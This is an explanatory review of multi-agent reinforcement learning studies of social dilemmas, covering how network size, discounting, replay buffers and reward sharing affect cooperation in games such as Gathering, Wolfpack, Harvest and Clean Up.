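A selfish partner is a much greater risk to a wolf that goes looking for it than to one that waits at the prey. The searching wolf may miss the hunt altogether, while the waiting wolf's partner is coming to the prey anyway. The dilemma therefore depends on how the wolves cooperate as well as on the bonus. If the reward for a joint capture were 3, wolves that waited would face no dilemma, because waiting would bring a higher reward whatever the partner did, but they would still have to learn how to do it.

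### The larger networks hunted together more

Leibo and colleagues then compared wolves with two network sizes across a range of group bonuses. In DeepMind's announcement, they show that the lone-wolf capture rate fell as the bonus rose and was lower for the larger network. In Gathering, by contrast, the larger network had been more aggressive.

They attribute the Wolfpack result to the difficulty of coordinating. A wolf hunting alone can ignore its partner, but one hunting jointly has to act differently depending on whether its partner is close enough, which they argue takes a larger network. In the waiting example, a larger network might produce the pair that meets 90 per cent of the time and a smaller one the pair that meets 30 per cent of the time. Only the first pair earns more by waiting, even though both are equally selfish.

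The lone-wolf rate alone can't confirm this account, because it would also be high if small-network wolves waited just as often but their partners failed to turn up. Leibo and colleagues don't report how long wolves waited near the prey or how often a partner then arrived. Those figures would separate wolves that didn't try to cooperate from wolves that tried and failed. They also don't report results from pairing a large network with a small one, which would show whether one skilled wolf is enough.

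Leibo and colleagues varied two other properties of the agents, and one of the results supports the skill account. Wolves hunted alone less when their replay buffer, the store of past experience from which an agent learns, held ten times as many steps as the default. The paper suggests that the extra experience gave the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate. Old experience can also mislead an agent whose partner has since changed, as Foerster and colleagues warned, but here the benefit seems to have been greater. The network stayed the same size, so practice can apparently produce some of the cooperation that the paper attributes to capacity.

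In the other result, agents that gave more weight to future rewards hunted alone more often. One would expect the opposite from the waiting example, because waiting means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 3 that is 20 steps away is worth about 2.45 now, so a wolf should wait for it rather than take the reward of 1 for an immediate capture. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth only about 0.36 now, so the wolf should not wait.

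Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of patience in Gathering, where the benefit of tagging a rival is delayed, but don't explain its effect in Wolfpack. Perhaps patient agents found Wolfpack harder to learn because their estimates depend on events further ahead, including more of a changing partner's behavior, though nobody has shown this. Something besides the incentive to wait must also have affected how the wolves hunted.

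### Whether joint hunting needs a complex policy

Two later studies also trained agents to hunt in groups. Neither tested the effect of network size, so they can't confirm or refute the 2017 result, but they are relevant to how much skill and goodwill a joint hunt requires.

In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues asked whether predators could learn to take on different roles, as lions and chimpanzees do, without any built-in ability to reason about each other. The predators and the prey were all independent learners using deep Q-networks, like the wolves of 2017. They moved around a square arena, and the predators had 30 seconds to catch the prey. The team varied three things:

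- the number of predators, from one to three;
- the predators' acceleration, which was 120, 100 or 80 per cent of the prey's;
- whether a capture rewarded every predator or only the one that made it.

When predators were at least as fast as the prey, even one alone succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes, so partners could add little. Slower predators rarely succeeded alone, but their success rate rose steeply with their numbers. The team compared this rise with what independent hunters would achieve. If one predator succeeds in 10 per cent of episodes, for example, two hunting independently should succeed in 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Groups of slow predators succeeded much more often than independent hunters would, except for pairs in which only the captor earned the reward.

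Pairs of predators that shared the reward divided the work. Tsutsui and colleagues mapped where the predators and prey spent their time, then correlated each predator's map with the prey's. Without sharing, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.78, because both predators chased the prey. With sharing, they were 0.65 and 0.01, because one predator chased the prey while the other lay in wait elsewhere.

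The team produced similar behaviour with a few hand-written rules, even though it looks sophisticated. Each predator checks which of the two is closer to the prey and how far away the other predator is. One predator then chooses between chasing, taking a shortcut and approaching directly. The other either chases or goes to a fixed ambush point near the top or bottom of the arena and stays there. The predators' trained networks were also small, with two layers of 64 units feeding into branches of 32.

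This doesn't necessarily undermine the claim that joint hunting requires a larger network, because the predators had an easier job than the wolves in one respect. They received everyone's positions and velocities as numbers, whereas the wolves had to find their partner in an image that showed only part of the map. A wolf's network has to use some of its capacity to work out where everything is, so a size that is ample for the predators could be too small for the wolves.

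A rule that can be stated in few words is not necessarily easy for a network to learn. Tsutsui and colleagues trained simple networks with 32 hidden units to copy hunters that followed hand-written rules, and in their reply to the journal's reviewers they reported an accuracy of 60 to 70 per cent at best. The hand-written rules also used ambush points taken from the trained predators, so learning had already solved part of the problem.

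The reviewers questioned how much the study revealed about the predators' reasoning. A network with no explicit model of its partner may still have an implicit one in its weights. In response, the team narrowed its claim to the absence of "theory of mind", the ability to infer what others think or want. The narrower claim still shows that learners can coordinate without a separate mechanism for making such inferences, but it doesn't establish how large a network they need.

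Pina, Artaud and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied network size to test whether larger networks could make up for a lack of communication between teammates. They concluded that designers need to consider network size and communication together. The experiment involved coordination but no social dilemma, because all the agents received the same team reward and none had a reason to defect.

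### Whether joint hunting needs shared rewards

In the study by Tsutsui and colleagues, sharing the reward helped pairs of predators, but groups of three did about equally well with and without it. When the reviewers asked about this, the team pointed to the arena's walls. Even predators rewarded only for their own captures sometimes trapped the prey against a wall or in another predator's path, so they benefited from each other's movements without sharing a reward.

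Biologists often treat sharing as a major incentive for hunting together, but the evidence is mostly correlational. *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022) tested the effect directly with multi-agent reinforcement learning and found that selfish predators coordinated robustly, while sharing made coordination worse. Shared rewards encouraged free-riding, and their benefits levelled off at a small group size. Sharing was also not a Nash equilibrium, because an individual could do better by changing its behaviour while the others kept sharing.

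Splitting prey among more predators can make free-riding worthwhile. Suppose the prey is worth 1, and joining the chase takes 0.1 in effort and raises the chance of a catch by 30 percentage points. Joining is worth 0.3 to a predator that would keep the whole prey and 0.15 to one that would split it equally with another, both more than the effort. If four predators split it equally, joining is worth only 0.075, so each does better to leave the chase to the others.

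The two studies disagree about pairs, for which Tsutsui and colleagues found sharing the reward useful. The difference may depend partly on how the predators help each other. A predator waiting in ambush may help with a capture without touching the prey, but it gets nothing if only the captor is rewarded. Sharing gives the ambusher a reward, but also gives the same reward to a predator that did nothing.

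Wolfpack's capture radius avoids much of this problem. A wolf has to be near the prey to earn the team reward, but it doesn't have to touch the prey itself. It also earns more when its partner is present. Wolves that maximize only their own returns therefore have enough incentive to hunt together, provided they can reach the same place in time.

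## Why the same change had opposite effects

Larger networks made agents attack each other more in Gathering and hunt together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that network size can affect behaviour differently even in two games with the same payoffs, because payoffs don't reflect how hard each behaviour is to learn. This differs from the simplest explanation, which is that the two games have different payoffs. The researchers' argument depends partly on how they measured the payoffs.

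### Measuring the payoffs of a game played over time

The rules of Gathering don't contain values for R, S, T and P. These depend on what two agents do to each other over 1,000 steps, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them by simulation:

1. Train cooperative policies in mild settings, with plentiful apples and short removals, and defecting policies in harsh ones.
2. Choose a setting to examine. Give each of two players one policy of each kind, and play all four pairings in that setting.
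3. Repeat with other policies until the average return for each pairing settles.
4. Test whether the four averages satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma.

Suppose three rounds of play in one Gathering setting give a player these returns (the numbers are invented):

| Player's policy | Rival's policy | Returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 62, 58, 60 | R = 60 |
| Cooperative | Defecting | 12, 18, 15 | S = 15 |
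| Defecting | Cooperative | 78, 70, 74 | T = 74 |
| Defecting | Defecting | 33, 27, 30 | P = 30 |

Mutual cooperation yields more than either mutual defection or being exploited, and 2R (120) exceeds T + S (89). Greed is 74 − 60 = 14 and fear is 30 − 15 = 15. Both are positive, so this setting is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

If the same policies play where apples are plentiful, the averages might be R = 100, S = 92, T = 98 and P = 88. An agent would then lose 2 apples by attacking a peaceful rival and 4 by fighting back against an aggressive one. Neither greed nor fear gives it a reason to defect, so this setting isn't a dilemma. The aggressive policies are aggressive in both settings, but they earn an agent more apples only in the harsher one.

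Leibo and colleagues repeated the procedure across many settings of both games and classified each resulting matrix by its greed and fear. They found mostly Prisoner's Dilemmas in Gathering and all three classic games in Wolfpack.

A matrix made this way is only a model of the game. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024), a survey of the method, points out that such a matrix usually covers only some of the possible strategies and that its payoffs come from noisy simulations. The 2017 matrices contain only two kinds of policy, so they would not show whether an agent that never fires but dodges well could do better than either.

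The payoffs also depend on how skilled the sampled agents are. If the defectors in the first example often missed, T might fall from 74 to 55, which is less than R. Greed would then disappear, and the same rules would produce a Stag Hunt as long as fear remained. Network size could therefore change the matrix, but Leibo and colleagues don't report separate matrices for small and large networks, so it is unclear whether it did.

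### Equal payoffs, unequal difficulty

Shooting a rival in Gathering and hunting with a partner in Wolfpack both require an agent to respond to the other agent. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is harder to learn and takes a larger network, which is why extra capacity increases defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

They expect the same contrast elsewhere. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor must coordinate for one to let the other pass, so cooperation is the harder behaviour. Blocking a rival's way also takes coordination, but in that case the coordination serves defection.

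An invented example shows how this can happen when the payoffs are identical. Two games both have the Stag Hunt payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1. In one game, defecting takes skill and cooperating is easy. In the other, cooperating takes skill and defecting is easy. An agent that tries the difficult behaviour and fails gets −1. A clumsy agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time and a skilled one 90 per cent. The table gives each agent's better choice and the average payoff of both choices.

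| Difficult behaviour | Agent | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting | Clumsy | Cooperate (4 against 0.6) | Cooperate (0 against −0.2) |
| Defecting | Skilled | Cooperate (4 against 2.6) | Defect (0.8 against 0) |
| Cooperating | Clumsy | Defect (3 against 1) | Defect (1 against −0.6) |
| Cooperating | Skilled | Cooperate (3.5 against 3) | Defect (1 against −0.1) |

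Skilled agents do best to match their partner in both games, as expected in a Stag Hunt. Clumsy agents do best to always cooperate in the first game and always defect in the second. Greater skill makes agents less cooperative in the first and more cooperative in the second only because unskilled agents start from opposite extremes. If network capacity has the same effect as skill, the difference between the games should shrink once networks are large enough to learn both behaviours well.

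The example doesn't work with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a selfish agent then earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. Being good at cooperating doesn't help it, so skilled agents defect in both games. This is a problem for the 2017 paper, which emphasises that Gathering and Wolfpack both contain Prisoner's Dilemmas. Learning difficulty can explain why more capable agents defect more in a Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting is hard, but not, on its own, why they would cooperate more in one where cooperating is hard.

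At least three explanations would make this result less surprising. Leibo and colleagues varied the group bonus in the network-size comparison and don't say which type of game each value produced, so the Wolfpack settings may have been Stag Hunts or not dilemmas at all. The wolves may also have learned policies that the matrix leaves out, such as hunting jointly when the partner is near and alone when it isn't. Or they may have settled on cooperation without finding their best responses to each other, which is possible for independent learners. The first explanation would also mean that payoffs contributed to the contrast between the games.

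### Discounting and replay moved both games the same way

Network size was the only one of three agent settings whose effect differed between the games:

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |
| Less discounting of future rewards | More defection | More defection |
| Larger replay buffer | Less defection | Less defection |

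Discounting affects aggression in Gathering because an agent gives up apples while it aims and benefits only later. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 apples a step for 10 steps while it lines up its shots, then gains 0.1 a step for the 25 steps that its rival is away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is worth 0.96 apples at the start and the gain 2.01, so tagging is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.9, the loss is worth 0.65 and the gain only 0.32, so it isn't. A more patient agent can therefore benefit from tagging even if its aim is no better.

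In other work, patience has made agents more cooperative. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) adds reputations to Q-learning and reports that cooperation rises markedly as the discount factor increases. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a study of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a higher discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until everyone cooperated.

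These results are consistent with the 2017 finding if partners can respond to past behaviour. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 for R, S, T and P, against a partner that copies its last move. Steady cooperation earns 3 every round, while steady defection earns 4 once and 1 from then on. Cooperation is worth more in total whenever the discount factor is above one third. The DeepMind agents had no memory that would let them reward or punish past behaviour in this way. In Gathering, looking further ahead mainly meant that they gave more weight to future time alone with the apples.

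The replay result is harder to reconcile with the learning-difficulty explanation. Aggression in Gathering fell when the buffer held 1,000 episodes of experience instead of 100. If aiming is the difficult skill, one might expect more experience to improve it and so increase aggression. Leibo and colleagues suggest that experience with a rival's policy also helps an agent avoid being tagged, and that it improves dodging more than aiming.

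A larger network might mainly help agents aim, while a larger buffer might mainly help them dodge. But Leibo and colleagues report no separate measure of either skill, so they could have explained a rise in aggression by better aim as easily as they explained the fall by better dodging.

A larger replay buffer keeps old experience for longer but doesn't make agents play more. In *Emergence of cooperation*, a higher learning rate made agents overwrite their past experience faster and undermined cooperation. A small buffer also discards experience sooner. This similarity suggests an explanation that doesn't involve dodging, though it may be a coincidence because the games and algorithms are different.

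### What the experiment left open

Leibo and colleagues explained the network-size effect after seeing it and did not test the explanation in a further experiment. They compared only two sizes, which the text of the paper doesn't specify, so they could see that behaviour changed but not whether it changes steadily with size or reverses at some point.

A reversal would not be very surprising. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examined how learning improves with computing power in two video-game environments. In one, Craftax, the best network size for a given amount of computation did not consistently rise or fall as computation increased. The study was about performance, not cooperation, but its result is a reason not to extrapolate from two data points.

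A more direct test would make the difficult behaviour easier. In Gathering, the test could give agents a wider beam or let them tag a rival with one hit. If poor aim held the small networks back, they should become more aggressive, and the gap between small and large networks should narrow. In Wolfpack, each wolf could receive its partner's position at every step. If small networks still hunted alone much more often than large ones, finding the partner was probably not the main obstacle.

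The 2017 team varied the capture radius, and a larger radius makes it easier for wolves to be close enough together, but they don't report how the radius interacted with network size. Demir and colleagues come close to the test for aiming, because their experiments with the apple game Harvest include an agent whose beam covers a larger area than the others'. However, they designed this setup to study cooperation between unequal players, not the effect of network size.

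Enlarging only one agent's network would also help separate the effects of an agent's own ability from those of its partner's or rival's. When both networks grow, both agents become more able, so these effects are mixed. In Gathering, an agent that aims better should attack more even if its rival has not improved. The rival might then fire more in response, or learn to stay out of range.

The outcome in Wolfpack is harder to predict. If a wolf waits at the prey, its skill doesn't help unless its partner comes. But a skilled wolf could instead follow a clumsy partner and be nearby when the partner catches the prey, which would earn both wolves the team reward. If one large network were enough to increase joint captures, the hard part of cooperating would be an individual skill, such as tracking another wolf. If both networks had to be large, the hard part would be learning to rely on each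 other.

There appears to be no published replication of the 2017 network-size result, and no study that enlarged only one agent's network. Researchers who train agents on social dilemmas usually treat network size as a technical setting. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), for example, tested layers of 32, 64 and 128 units to balance performance against the computation required. It also tested one, two and three hidden layers, and found that much deeper networks performed worse. Such tuning may produce the data needed to check the 2017 result, but its usual purpose is only to choose a network size.

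### Unable to learn, slow to learn or stuck

If the learning-difficulty explanation is right, a small network may be unable to represent the difficult behaviour at all, in which case no amount of training would help. Or it may be able to represent the behaviour but learn it more slowly, and the researchers may have stopped training before it caught up.

Evidence from other games makes slow learning plausible. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) used AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm, to train networks of different sizes to play the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Larger networks played better than smaller ones after the same amount of training data. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) found that performance, measured by the computation needed to reach it, followed a regular curve as network size and interaction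 with the environment increased. Within limits, more practice can therefore make up for a smaller network.

Neither study involved a social dilemma, where more practice may not have the same benefit. An agent learning Connect Four keeps practising the skill it needs, but a wolf that has learned to hunt alone may rarely hunt jointly again, so longer training could give it more practice at the wrong behaviour.

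A Stag Hunt experiment shows how agents can get stuck like this. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, placed two agents, a stag and two plants on a grid of five by five squares. Each agent could see the position of everything on the grid. The rewards were:

- 25 for each agent if both were on the stag's square together;
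- 2 for an agent that reached a plant;
- −1 for an agent that was on the stag's square alone.

An agent froze after its first reward, and the episode ended when both had received one. A pair could therefore earn 50 by hunting or 4 by foraging, but an agent that reached the stag before its partner lost its chance at the larger reward.

Yasir and colleagues made eight versions of the game. The agents started in fixed or random places, as did the stag, and the stag either moved towards the nearest agent or wandered at random. This let the team change how hard it was to cooperate without changing the rewards.

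The agents learned independently using proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts a policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. After 4 million training steps, pairs often hunted together in all four versions where the stag approached. In three of the four versions where the stag wandered, they almost always foraged.

Yasir and colleagues attribute this to complexity, by which they mean the number of random features. The results don't follow that number closely. Agents learned to hunt when both starting positions were random but the stag approached them, and failed when only the stag's movement was random. An approaching stag is easier to predict, so two agents can time their arrival together. This would fit the idea that difficulty coordinating matters, but agents also learned to hunt a wandering stag when they started in fixed places and the stag started in a random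 one.

The rewards help explain how clumsy agents could get stuck gathering plants. If q is the chance that the partner arrives on the stag's square at the same moment, going for the stag is worth 25q − (1 − q) on average. This exceeds the 2 from a plant only when q is above 3/26, or about 12 per cent. Two untrained agents chasing a wandering stag may fall below that, so both learn to prefer plants and neither gets the practice that would make hunting worthwhile.

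To find out whether agents could learn to hunt in the three difficult versions, Yasir and colleagues first trained them with no reward for foraging and a penalty of 0.5 for every step. They then restored the original rewards and removed the penalty. The agents earned far more than they could have by only foraging, so they were still hunting together in many episodes. Their networks could evidently represent a policy for joint hunting.

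Longer training did not produce the same improvement. The team searched for better training settings and ran agents for 48 million steps, 12 times as long as before, but without the preliminary stage the agents still foraged. They look more stuck than slow to learn, though a much longer run might have worked.

The team then built empirical payoff matrices as Leibo and colleagues had, using the specially trained agents as cooperators and the foragers as defectors. They averaged each cell over 5,000 episodes. In all three versions below the stag wanders, and the payoffs are those of one of the two players:

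| What else is random | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | −13.27 | 1.49 |
| Agents' starting places | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | −8.81 | 1.48 |
| All starting places | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | −6.42 | 1.53 |

All three are Stag Hunts. Greed is strongly negative, because an agent loses a lot by abandoning a partner that hunts, and fear is small. R is well below 25 even for cooperators, and it falls as more of the game becomes random. The measured payoffs partly reflect how hard it is for the agents to meet, so a matrix of this kind depends on the agents' skill as well as on the rules.

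Hunting is the risk-dominant choice in the usual technical sense, which for a game like this means that it does better against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the first row of the table, hunting earns 7.89 on average against such a partner, compared with 2.00 for foraging. Foraging becomes the better choice for a skilled hunter only when the chance that its partner will forage reaches about 90 per cent. Yasir and colleagues use the term differently. They describe foraging as the risk-dominant outcome, meaning the safer choice when a partner may not cooperate.

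Another experiment also suggests that fear was not the main obstacle. The team trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. This policy had no partner to distrust or exploit, so it faced no social dilemma, but it still failed to learn joint hunting in the same three versions.

This supports the general claim that learning difficulty can decide whether agents cooperate when the rewards stay the same. It doesn't show that larger networks would have helped, because Yasir and colleagues did not vary network size. It does suggest another possible reading of the 2017 result, which is that the small networks may have been able to represent joint hunting or accurate shooting but settled into easier behaviour before learning the harder behaviour. Researchers could test this by first training small networks with rewards for only the harder behaviour, then restoring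 the normal rewards. If the networks kept up the harder behaviour, that would show their size had not made it impossible.

### Size and consistency between runs

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, compared network sizes in a social dilemma where an agent cooperates or defects by selecting a single action, with no aiming or movement. They trained groups of five agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, an agent could give up some of its reward to punish another agent. Each agent used separate deep Q-networks, each with one hidden layer, for playing, punishing and, in some experiments, choosing a partner.

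Dasgupta and Musolesi compared layers of 64 and 128 units, repeating each experiment 20 times. When agents could punish their own partners, the results varied much more between runs with 64 units than with 128, so the researchers chose the larger network. They don't claim that it made agents more or less cooperative in general.

Consistency across runs can still affect average cooperation. Suppose every run ends with nearly all the agents cooperating or nearly all defecting. If 12 of 20 runs end in cooperation with a small network and 18 of 20 with a large one, average cooperation rises from about 60 to about 90 per cent. Cooperative groups behave the same way at both sizes, but the increase could easily be misread as showing that agents with larger networks are more cooperative.

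Leibo and colleagues plot average behaviour for each network size but don't say how many training runs each average covers. The large networks may have behaved differently in every run, or they may have learned the difficult behaviour in more of the runs. The second possibility fits the learning-difficulty explanation, since agents that failed to learn the difficult behaviour would be left with the easier one, which was collecting apples peacefully in Gathering and hunting alone in Wolfpack. But it would also mean that the small networks sometimes learned to aim or to hunt together as well as the large ones did, only less often.

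## Shared resources, where learning to harvest well can ruin the harvest

The network-size experiments compared different agents after training. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) instead followed one group of agents as they got better at a game. Unlike in Gathering, the apples in this game grow back faster when more of them remain, and not at all once an area is bare. As the agents learned to harvest faster, they ended up with fewer apples.

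### Apples that grow back only near other apples

This commons game kept much of Gathering's design, including its controls, episode length and default learning agents. Tagging was easier because the beam was five squares wide and a single hit removed an agent for 25 steps. The groups were also larger, with 12 agents in the experiments on territory.

At each step, the chance that an empty spot grows an apple depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it. The chance is zero with no apples, 1 per cent with one or two, 5 per cent with three or four and 10 per cent with five or more.

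A small invented patch shows what these chances imply. It has five places for apples in the shape of a plus sign, so every place is within two squares of the others. An agent starts with a full patch, picks apples until a certain number remain, and then takes only the new ones.

| Apples left standing | Empty places | Chance of regrowth at each | New apples per step | Total harvest in 1,000 steps |
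|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | about 44 |
| 2 | 3 | 1% | 0.03 | about 33 |
| 3 | 2 | 5% | 0.10 | about 102 |
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | about 51 |

An agent that takes all five apples gets nothing more from the patch, while one that always leaves three collects about 20 times as many.

Whether a selfish agent should leave the last apple depends on how many others share the patch. Taking it earns a reward of 1, but no more apples grow there. Leaving it yields 0.04 new apples a step, which are worth about 4 in total to an agent on its own with a discount factor of 0.99. If five agents share the new apples equally, each agent's share is worth only about 0.8, so each does better to take the last apple. An agent that expects another to take the apple anyway also has no reason to leave it.

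### The harvest fell as the agents improved

In this game an agent's score can rise because it harvests wisely or because it strips the orchard before the others do. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four measures of how a whole group is doing:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all agents collect the same amount and about 0.08 if one agent out of 12 collects everything.
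- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and a lower score means that most of the apples came early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as in the version of Gathering with ten agents.

A single agent on a small map improved steadily and came close to the best possible harvesting policy. Groups went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity.

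For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were too clumsy to do much damage. At first they wandered at random and picked up apples they came across, and efficiency was already near its peak. They learned to head for dense patches, so sustainability slowly fell. They also found no use for the beam and stopped firing it, so peace rose.

Then the agents became good enough at harvesting to strip the orchard. Sustainability dropped sharply and efficiency collapsed. At the worst point, they ate every apple by about halfway through the episode and collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.

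From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels. Peace fell at the same time because the agents had learned to tag each other, at first only when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. Tagging always kept some agents out of the game, so fewer were picking apples and the orchard had time to regrow.

Later papers describe this recovery differently. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, write that the agents adopt more sustainable harvesting strategies, while *Gossip Agents* attributes the recovery to exclusion rather than voluntary restraint. A comparison in the original paper supports the exclusion account. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, sustainability ended up considerably lower, and agents often exhausted the apples before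 the end of the episode.

### Who gained from keeping others out

An agent that controls a patch alone has good reason to preserve it, because it will collect the future apples itself. Perolat and colleagues let only one agent in a group of 12 use the beam, to see whether agents could learn to take control of a patch. That agent learned to patrol a small part of the map, drive the others away and keep its own apples growing. The other 11 mostly exhausted the rest of the map, and each earned less than the agent with the beam.

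The team then gave every agent the beam and changed the walls. When each region had a single entrance, agents could keep others out more easily, and rewards became much less equal. The first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up when all the regions were equally rich, but never did when one region had apples packed more densely, which made them grow faster. On maps with more entrances or no inner walls, being the first to learn brought no lasting advantage.

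So exclusion could save the apples, but the benefits often went to the agents that excluded others. After 3,000 episodes, agents that tagged earned more than agents that didn't, however many others were tagging. Every agent therefore had a reason to tag, even though the average return was highest when seven of them did not.

In an appendix, Perolat and colleagues also mixed network sizes within a group, which hardly anyone else has done. They plotted the returns of agents with one layer of five units against those of agents with two layers of 32, but did not discuss the result. Returns alone wouldn't directly show which kind of agent was more restrained.

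### Why selfish agents failed in Harvest and Clean Up

Hughes and colleagues followed this work in 2018 with two games for five agents. One of them, Harvest, is similar to the commons game, but its apples regrow more slowly. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of regrowing an apple if three or more apples are nearby, and a 0.5 per cent chance if only one is.

In Clean Up, apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows their growth, which stops when waste covers 40 per cent of the water. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow. An agent can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but it earns no reward for doing so and collects no apples while it is at the river. Agents that stay in the field get the new apples first.

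Cooperation in Harvest requires agents to pass up an immediate reward, while in Clean Up it requires at least some of them to do work that isn't directly rewarded.

Agents that learned only from their own rewards reached poor outcomes in both games. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons:

- The group has to change its behaviour together, because one restrained or hard-working agent mainly benefits the others.
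- An agent has to connect an action now with consequences much later. This is called credit assignment, and it is difficult even for one agent, because many other events happen in between.

Agents in both games could also fine each other. A successful fine reduced the reward of the agent that imposed it by 1 and the target's reward by 50. The target stayed in the game, so fining did not relieve pressure on the apples the way tagging did in the commons game.

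### Adding a dislike of unequal rewards

Many people in economic experiments will give up money to avoid an unequal outcome. Hughes and colleagues adapted an existing model of this preference, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, and added it to the agents' rewards. Agent i in a group of N learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α ÷ (N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β ÷ (N − 1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is its ordinary reward and the sums run over the other agents. The term with α is a penalty for having less than others, which the paper compares to envy. The term with β is a penalty for having more, which it compares to guilt.

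The values of e are running totals of recent rewards. Without them, an agent would feel guilty whenever it picked an apple at a moment when nobody else did. At each step an agent's total shrinks slightly and then increases by its new reward:

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the usual discount factor and λ sets how quickly older rewards fade. Every agent could see everyone's running total.

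The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has a running total of 6 and the other four have 2 each. The leader is 4 ahead of each of the others, so its guilt penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. Each of the others is 4 behind the leader and level with the rest, so its average gap is 1 and its envy penalty is 5 × 1 = 5.

In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents collected many more apples than ordinary learners did, and two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that has more than the others can reliably reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for them. But most of the group had to be guilty for this to work, since selfish agents could exploit the ones that cleaned. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

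In Harvest the pattern was reversed. Guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent out of five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. Each fine reduced the combined reward of the two agents involved by 51, the value of 51 apples, so fining cancelled much of what the group gained from the healthier orchard.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties for inequality. The agents could then no longer easily connect the penalties with what they had done, and the benefit disappeared. A motive to cooperate therefore helped only when the agents could learn from it.

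### A missing skill or a missing reason

An agent may fail to cooperate because it doesn't know how, or because it knows how but gets more reward by doing something else. More training can fix the first problem, but in the second case it may make the agent better at the uncooperative behavior, as it did in the tragedy phase of the commons game.

The best evidence on which of these was missing in Harvest comes from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained an agent alone to learn how the orchard worked, then added others one at a time, up to seven. Each agent learned from its own reward. With two to four agents, the orchard stayed healthy in all five training runs. With five or more, the agents ate everything and the harvest collapsed.

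The agents had already learned to preserve apples in smaller groups. As the group grew, each agent received a smaller share of the benefit, as in the calculation with the last apple. But coordination also gets harder with more agents, so success in smaller groups doesn't by itself rule out that the agents lacked a skill they needed in larger ones.

Willis and colleagues then kept all seven agents and made them share rewards. Each kept a fraction s of what it earned and divided the rest equally among the others. The team lowered s in stages, continuing the training each time:

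| Share of own reward kept | Group's average total reward |
|---|---|
| 46% | 208 |
| 33% | 295 |
| 29% | 540 |
| 25% | 510 |
| 22% | 524 |

At 29 per cent, an agent still valued its own apple two and a half times as much as an apple eaten by any one of the others. Yet that level was enough to restore the harvest with the same orchard and number of agents. So difficulty coordinating can't fully explain the collapse, although the agents did get more practice at each stage.

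Clean Up was different because the skill was also hard to learn. An agent facing a very dirty river may have to clean for many steps before any apples grow, and an untrained agent is unlikely to do that by chance. Willis and colleagues first trained an agent in an easier version where any cleaning produced some apples, then used it as the starting point for the other agents. With this start, selfish groups did not collapse as the number of agents rose, though the researchers caution that the agents may still have cleaned too little.

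### Newer results in both games

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) sped up these experiments in *SocialJax* by rebuilding nine social dilemmas, mostly from DeepMind's Melting Pot test suite, to run in parallel on graphics processors. Training is at least 50 times faster than with the original versions. A billion steps of a simple game take under three hours instead of about 150.

They also varied how much agents shared their rewards. In the table, 0 means that an agent learned only from its own reward, and 1 means that it valued everyone's rewards equally. The figures are average returns.

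| Value placed on another agent's reward | Harvest, open map | Harvest, two rooms with one entrance each | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 1,260 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 1,780 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 1,310 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 | 970 |

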